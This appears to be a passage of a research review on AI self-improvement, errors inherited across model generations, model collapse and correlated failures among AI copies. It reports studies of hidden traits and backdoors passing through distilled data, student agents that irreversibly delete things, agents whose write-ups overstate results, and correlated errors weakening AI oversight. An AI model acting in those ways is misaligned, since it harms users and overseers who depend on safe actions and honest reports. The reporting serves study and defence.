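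In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden considered what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. They expected *λ*/*β* to start near or slightly above 1 and fall as software approached its physical limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

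Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose model of the chip economy appeared in the previous section, expected slower and broader change. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they found it plausible that AI able to replace most human labor could raise economic growth about tenfold, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. In April 2025 they told Patel that such AI was still about 30 years away. They doubted that software could advance rapidly on its own, because past improvements in algorithms had depended on growing computing power. They also considered the term "intelligence explosion" too narrow, like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

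Both pairs think copied workers could eventually lead to extraordinary growth. They disagree mainly about whether a lab can achieve that growth with a nearly fixed stock of chips, which depends on how far labor can replace experiments. The 30-year estimate looks too slow after 2026, but the past year's progress doesn't settle the disagreement, because labs kept adding chips.

The two kinds of feedback can also work together. Davidson and three economists showed in 2026 how to combine the software loop with an economic one, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues' version adds the strengths of the loops. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out alone, but if economic loops add 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. That acceleration would happen at the speed of building data centers, which is slower than copying files.

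### An explosion from broad deployment

Copies that do ordinary jobs might also speed up progress, even if none of them does AI research. If one model could merge what its copies learned in every occupation, as Patel proposed to Sutskever, it would know more than any person could. A better model would attract more customers, and the experience gained from their work would improve it further.

This loop also has a threshold, at *ab* = 1 in the following model. Let *D* be the experience gathered so far. Suppose capability grows as *D*^*b*, and the amount of work customers give the model grows as capability to the power *a*. If new experience arrives in proportion to that work, the growth rate of *D* is proportional to *D*^(*ab* − 1). Ten times as much experience then raises the growth rate by 58% if *ab* is 1.2, but lowers it by 68% if *ab* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *ab* for a deployed AI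 system.

Several things could make *ab* fall over time. Customers stop adding new experience when their requests resemble millions of earlier ones. If the model already has an instance in every job, improving it can't bring in more jobs, although it might do harder work in the ones it has. Merging may also lose some of what the copies learned, and some customers won't share their data. Reed thinks broad ability requires deployment, and therefore expects the process to be laborious and expensive.

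When Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever talked about economic growth instead. He thought rapid growth was likely, or at least very possible, because companies would have a strong reason to deploy an AI that learned any job quickly. But he also said that the world is very big and that different parts of it move at different speeds. Regulation might stop deployment in some places, and countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He called the outcome hard to predict. He expected the copies to learn a lot on the job, but he didn't say that these gains would speed up further gains.

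There is little sign of such growth so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their firms mostly used models that didn't learn from their work, so the survey is weak evidence about a system that does.

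### The evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence that a lab is multiplying its AI workers comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the share was probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. The figure also doesn't measure how much the extra work achieved.

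For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

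Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that this implies a much larger speedup in the researchers' work. Capability also depends on training compute, which did not speed up in the same way, so software progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

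Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation. It notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit late. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and that it did not appear on a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. If this explanation is right, copied researchers had little to do with either jump. Even METR's 80% would combine the effects of better models, faster work and more copies.

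A second kind of measurement is how well a model predicts unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released this data for OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the results for 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

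gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. The loss figures can't show whether AI researchers found the improvements, let alone whether running more of them helped.

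Loss also misses part of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out gains from later reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomized trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The trial used a single task with a clear score, and it varied the quality of the AI rather than the number of copies.

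*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do a whole research project without people. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but still didn't fully solve the task.

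This test covered only one project, but it is more relevant to copying than the loss data are, because a lab would copy exactly this kind of researcher. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of finding a technique as good as the human one, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Somebody would then have to pick out a good result from 100 equally confident write-ups. If the model can't come up with such a technique at all, more copies won't help. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

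Checking results is also becoming a bottleneck in other sciences. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

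The survey measured people who use AI as a tool, not copied researchers, and scientists may misjudge how much time they save. It does show that laboratory work could hold up extra copies. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that scientists get less help from AI in the laboratory. A thousand more copies could propose a thousand more drugs in an afternoon, but each drug would still need the same months of testing in cells, animals and patients.

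## Errors passed from one model generation to the next

When AI systems produce more work than people can check, mistakes in the unchecked work can end up in the next model's training data.

An exact copy of a model has the same faults as the original, but a successor's faults are harder to predict. The old model's faults may persist, weaken, grow stronger or disappear, and the transfer can introduce new ones. An inherited error is a fault that reappears in a successor because of how the developer made the successor.

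Suppose 40% of a model's answers show a bad habit, and each successor's rate is *r* times its predecessor's. If *r* is 0.9, the habit appears in 14% of answers after ten generations. If *r* is 1.1, it appears in 94% after nine. Researchers have started to measure *r*, but the best-documented case from a commercial lab arose by accident.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

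The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain part of that, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. For the same tasks, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for sounding Nerdy tended to be higher for answers with those words.

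OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the model's general behavior.

OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as examples for later training. When it searched GPT-5.5's training examples, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a tic more common, the tic appears in generated examples, and training on those examples makes it more common still.

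In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce these mentions.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | OpenAI measured this in its audit |
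| The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting | OpenAI measured both mention rates and inferred the spread from their parallel rise |
| Creature words got into GPT-5.5's training examples | OpenAI found them there |
| Those examples strengthened the habit in GPT-5.5 | OpenAI inferred this |

OpenAI could have tested the last step by training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples, but it does not report doing so. GPT-5.5 may also have picked up the habit from the same reward during its own training. In that case, OpenAI made the same mistake twice, and GPT-5.5 did not inherit all of the habit from the earlier model.

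### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search for goblins because the word appeared in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed that a trait can also pass through data that never mentions it, which they call subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything that was not in the right number format and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

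Harmful traits can also be passed on this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, training already known to make a model give malicious answers on other subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school math problems, and the researchers kept only correct and harmless-looking ones, a student trained on them gave such answers about 8% of the time.

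A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose its liking for owls depends on one weight, *w*₁, and its answer to a number puzzle is *w*₁ + *w*₂. Training the teacher to like owls raises *w*₁ by 0.2, which also raises its puzzle answer by 0.2. If a student starts with the teacher's original weights, training it to match the new puzzle answer raises both weights by 0.1, because they affect the answer equally. The increase in *w*₁ gives the student half of the teacher's added liking for owls, although it was trained only on the number puzzle.

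In a larger network, let Δ be the list of small changes that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *g* be the list of slopes of the puzzle answer with respect to each weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives *g*·Δ, the change in the teacher's answer. A student that imitates this answer changes its weights in proportion to (*g*·Δ)*g*. The overlap between its change and the teacher's is then proportional to

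(*g*·Δ)*g* · Δ = (*g*·Δ)²,

which is never negative. A small enough step of imitation therefore cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever the puzzle. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, since otherwise the slopes differ.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues' experiments with numbers fitted the theory. A preference passed between copies of the same model, and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights, but not between other pairs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer in either direction between the open models OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, Qwen chose the tiger 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%.

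That result now looks less clear-cut. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. They counted the students with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
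|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

So transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, though it is far weaker without one. The typical gain across different models is smaller than the figures in the last column, because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. An experiment with fewer students could easily miss an effect this small. The largest gains between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

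Results differ for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own writing. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In their comparison of small Pythia models, transfer was not consistently stronger when the student and teacher shared a base model. Part of the explanation is that a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in passages about something else, and the student copies that. In one version of the method, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation eliminated most, but not all, of the transfer. Alibaba and DeepSeek both use on-policy distillation to build their models, so this kind of transfer may matter more in practice than transfer through number sequences.

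### How much data it takes, and which traits get through

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model's hidden trait comes through more clearly when the student trains on more of the teacher's data. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal increased more than its preference for any other animal in only 2 of 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, this happened in 14. When trained on less data, the student often learned a similar preference instead, such as liking lions when the teacher loved tigers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also found that students developed preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's.

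The same happened with a malicious teacher. Its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who tests a small sample of generated data before generating the rest could therefore see a weak effect, or the wrong one. Repeating the same examples did not work as well as adding new ones. On-policy distillation needed much less variety. Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred texts used many times over, presumably because each token comes with the teacher's whole list of probabilities.

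Some properties pass much more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares the transfer of test knowledge with that of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The backdoored teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on text from these teachers refused about 1% of such requests, hardly more than before training. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%, although none had seen an example of the backdoor. A backdoor barely affects the text a teacher writes when the trigger is absent, but it seems to leave traces in the probabilities.

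In some models, teachers passed test knowledge to students even through numbers, but the effect was uneven. The smallest Qwen student gained 6.3 points on a set of science questions after training on numbers from a teacher that had studied similar questions. Numbers from an ordinary teacher lowered its score by 2.6 points. On a harder test, however, the ordinary teacher's numbers produced more than half of the same student's gain, and the Gemma students gained almost nothing on the science questions.

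Habits of action can also pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things, had it plan harmless tasks such as writing reports, and threw out every plan that mentioned deletion. On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

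Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions still scored 6.9%, apparently because the short plans taught it to act at once. Dang and colleagues then let the agents investigate before acting and carried out their commands. The deletion-trained students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the reversible-action student and 6.4% for the original model. Three training runs of the main experiment varied widely, scoring 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited destruction.

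### Ten generations of owls

All these experiments stop after one handover. In September 2026, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed a trait through ten handovers in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to favor owls, had it continue number sequences, and kept only the answers made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on those numbers, had that copy write the numbers for the next one, and so on. They ran three separate lineages this way and asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal.

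| Generation | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% |
| Teacher | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 21.1% |

The rate fell most at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. This share rose from about 86% per step in the first half of the chain to about 93% in the second.

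Vo and colleagues also measured how learning a preference for owls had shifted the teachers' internal activity, and how far each student's activity had moved in the same direction. By generation ten, the students' internal shift was still about 57% as large as the teacher's, though they mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

When the researchers removed Qwen's standard opening instructions, which had been present throughout the students' training, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question. To test whether this shift could affect answers, the researchers took the difference between a generation-ten student's activity and the original Qwen's, and added it to the original while it answered. With the standard instructions still removed, the original Qwen then mentioned owls in 18.9%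 of its answers. A developer could test such a student, see no sign of the trait, and pass the trait on to the next model.

It is less clear how often a trait would last this long. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because most of their output passed the digits-only filter. Eight teachers trained in the same way all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, very little output passed, and the trait disappeared immediately. The study also used one fairly small model and a harmless preference, and each student learned only from its predecessor's numbers, whereas a commercial successor would also learn from a lot of other data.

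Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish or level off. If the internal measure keeps following the curve that fits it so far, it will fall by only about 7% each time the chain doubles in length, and will still be at 45% of the teacher's level after 100 generations.

### When a trait grows stronger

Goblins became more common from one model to the next, while owls gradually became less common. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied when a trait grows stronger. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on the old ones' outputs.

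When every cycle started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough data, a mystical tone lasted 20 cycles without getting stronger. Only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents showed growth, and growth was fragile in chat training too. In one case, the superstitious trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded when it had learned from 26. Models in which a trait grew also tended to stop making sense, and one eventually wrote almost only emojis.

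Preference training, which pushes a model toward preferred answers and away from rejected ones, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the latest version better. The traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original weights. Restarting discards the weight changes from earlier cycles instead of adding to them.

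This makes frequent updating riskier than occasional replacement, at least for traits that users or automatic rewards happen to favor. Cursor, which updates its model every few hours, could run this risk, although a habit that users dislike should lower the model's reward.

### Model collapse

Successive generations of models can lose knowledge as well as retain flaws. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They use the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of information about the original data when models train on earlier models' output. Rare content disappears first, and later the output can become narrow and bear little resemblance to what people wrote.

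One cause of collapse is that any sample leaves things out. Suppose a word makes up three of every million tokens. There is then about a 5% chance that a million tokens of generated text won't contain it. If the word is missing, a student model trained only on that text can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on the student's output. Collapse can also happen because a model is too simple to represent the data, or because the training method fits the model to the data badly.

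The effect of sampling is easiest to calculate for a bell curve, also called a Gaussian. Suppose the first model learns about people's heights by measuring *n* people and recording their average and their variance, the average squared distance from that average. It then generates *n* heights from a bell curve with those two numbers. The next model measures the generated heights, and so on. The points in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the measured variance comes out a little too small:

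expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. About 37% of the original variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% remains after 500.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate the variance, as Shumailov and colleagues did. The expected variance then stays constant, but they proved that the variance in any actual chain still goes to zero. This happens because the random errors multiply. A variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its original value. With the correction and *n* = 100, about half of all chains will have less than 36% of their variance left after 100 generations, while a few with very large variances keep the average at 100%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome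 of a single chain is what matters, since a developer can't afford to train many and average them.

This kind of collapse is slow when there is plenty of data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that a bell curve refitted to *n* samples in each generation takes roughly *n* generations to collapse. They also showed that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text, so common words in a large collection would last for a very long time. But their proof assumes nearly ideal learning, and real networks make other errors.

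Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model, OPT-125m, on imitation Wikipedia articles produced by the previous generation. The later models predicted real articles less well. Their output became more predictable overall but also included some text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

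### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that experiments of this kind throw away most or all of the old data at each generation, whereas on the internet new text accumulates alongside the old. They compared the two cases for a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is *E* and each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *k* generations is *kE*. If the data accumulates, it is

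*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*. By generation *k*, the newest data is only 1/*k* of the total, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*k* as much and adds only 1/*k*² to the squared error.

| Generation | Error if new data replaces old | Error if data accumulates | Error with the same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *E* | *E* | *E* |
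| 2 | 2*E* | 1.25*E* | about 0.5*E* |
| 10 | 10*E* | 1.55*E* | about 0.1*E* |
| 100 | 100*E* | 1.63*E* | about 0.01*E* |

In small language models trained on children's stories, error also rose over the generations when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. With an image model trained on faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

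The last column of the table, which is not from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, helps explain why the dispute has continued. It shows roughly how the error would fall if all the added data were real and plentiful. Accumulating generated data keeps the tenth model from getting much worse than the first, but it is still no better despite having ten times as much data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The tenth model has collapsed by that standard, but not by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' standard, because its error has an upper limit.

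In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then leveled off, and only one called it collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation paper, think the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic conditions, chiefly the deletion of all earlier data. They take the loss of rare material more seriously.

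Later work has mostly been about how much real data is enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stop falling without growing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable with purely generated data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and a small fixed proportion is not enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes over time.

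Much of this theory assumes that developers train on whatever a model produces, but Alibaba removed wrong and repetitive solutions from the generated data it used to train its Qwen3 models. Checking an answer against a known result adds information the model did not have, so the calculations for unfiltered data do not directly apply.

The leading labs' models show no sign of a general collapse. OpenAI's base models improved at predicting unseen code faster in 2026 than in the years before, even though AI had by then written much of the text on the web. But that measure averages over many tokens, so it would barely change if a model forgot something that came up once in ten million tokens.

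## The same fault in every copy at once

Copying can pass a fault on to later models, and it can also put the fault into many systems at once. A correlated failure occurs when many systems fail on the same case because they share a fault.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read X-rays, and each system misses 1% of tumors. If the systems err independently, about ten will miss any given tumor, and a patient whose tumor is missed at one hospital has a 99% chance of having it found at a second. If the hospitals all run exact copies of one model that always reads an image the same way, they will all miss the same 1% of tumors, so a second opinion won't help even though the error rate is the same.

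### What a thousand copies are worth

Suppose *n* systems estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers. Each system's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two systems have correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average then has the variance

(1/*n*²) × [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] = *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

The first term in the square brackets comes from the *n* separate errors, and the second comes from the overlap between each error and the other *n* − 1. Adding systems shrinks (1 − *ρ*)/*n* toward zero but does not change *ρ*.

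The average of *m* independent systems has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent judges that the *n* systems are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.5, the average of a thousand copies' judgments has a variance of 0.5005*σ*², about the same as the average of two independent judges' judgments, and using a million copies barely lowers it.

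| Correlation | 10 systems | 1,000 systems | 1 million systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula assumes that all the systems are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also leaves out any bias they share. If every copy's estimates are 10% too high on average, the average of a million copies will be 10% too high as well.

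### Varied prompts, contexts and random sampling

An owner might try to lower *ρ* by giving each copy a different prompt or by making its choice of words more random. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many piano tuners a city has. Each answer's error combined a part that the model repeated every time it answered that question and a part that varied at random between attempts.

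Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If the true figure is 1 million and a model's guesses scatter around 10 million, averaging many guesses gives a stable estimate of about 10 million. The repeated part of the error made up about 91% of the variance for a typical model, so 30 attempts were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%.

More random sampling changed a team's error by at most about 1%. Letting the copies debate for three rounds cut their disagreement by 93% but did not change their shared error. Giving each agent in a mixed team its own method for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, though this could be due to chance. The models were small and had little room to reason, so stronger models might gain more.

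Sampling is more useful when something can check the answers, because one correct attempt out of a hundred is then enough. Giving one copy a different context can also add information. If one copy has a blood test result that the others lack, it may get a diagnosis right that they all get wrong. But if one copy misreads that result because of a fault in what it learned, the others would misread it in the same way.

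### Different models also err together

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

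Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead do so on 91%, they show half of the possible extra agreement, since (91 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version of this measure that also considers which wrong answer each model favors. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more capable groups had more overlap in their mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this.

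Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The pattern was less clear on a second dataset, where the errors of three Gemini models were hardly more correlated than those of the small models.

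Models with more highly correlated errors can still share fewer mistakes. The three leading models were wrong about 8% of the time and the small ones about 34%. At those rates, two of the leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, and two of the small ones on about 16%. Agreement between leading models is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still more likely to be right than agreement between small ones.

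In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine somewhat older models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while ten human answers were equivalent to four to six. When all nine models agreed, they differed from the majority of 100 people 9% of the time. Changing the prompt or the randomness made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

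| Source | Systems | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 attempts by one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models making forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 |

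Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among them could get those right. That is only 17 problems, but it is more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted.

Voting can produce a wrong answer even when some model gave the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

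Some of the apparent agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and in some cases the models agreed because the official answer was mistaken. Faulty tests probably aren't the main explanation, since Fortuna and Bertalanič saw little change after removing the questions with suspect answers. Shared training text is a plausible cause, but none of these studies establishes it.

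### Twin studies of models

Twin studies help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing by comparing people who share different amounts of each. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pretraining data recipes, they used three models pretrained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They measured how often every finished model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests, and compared the results request by request.

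| What two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

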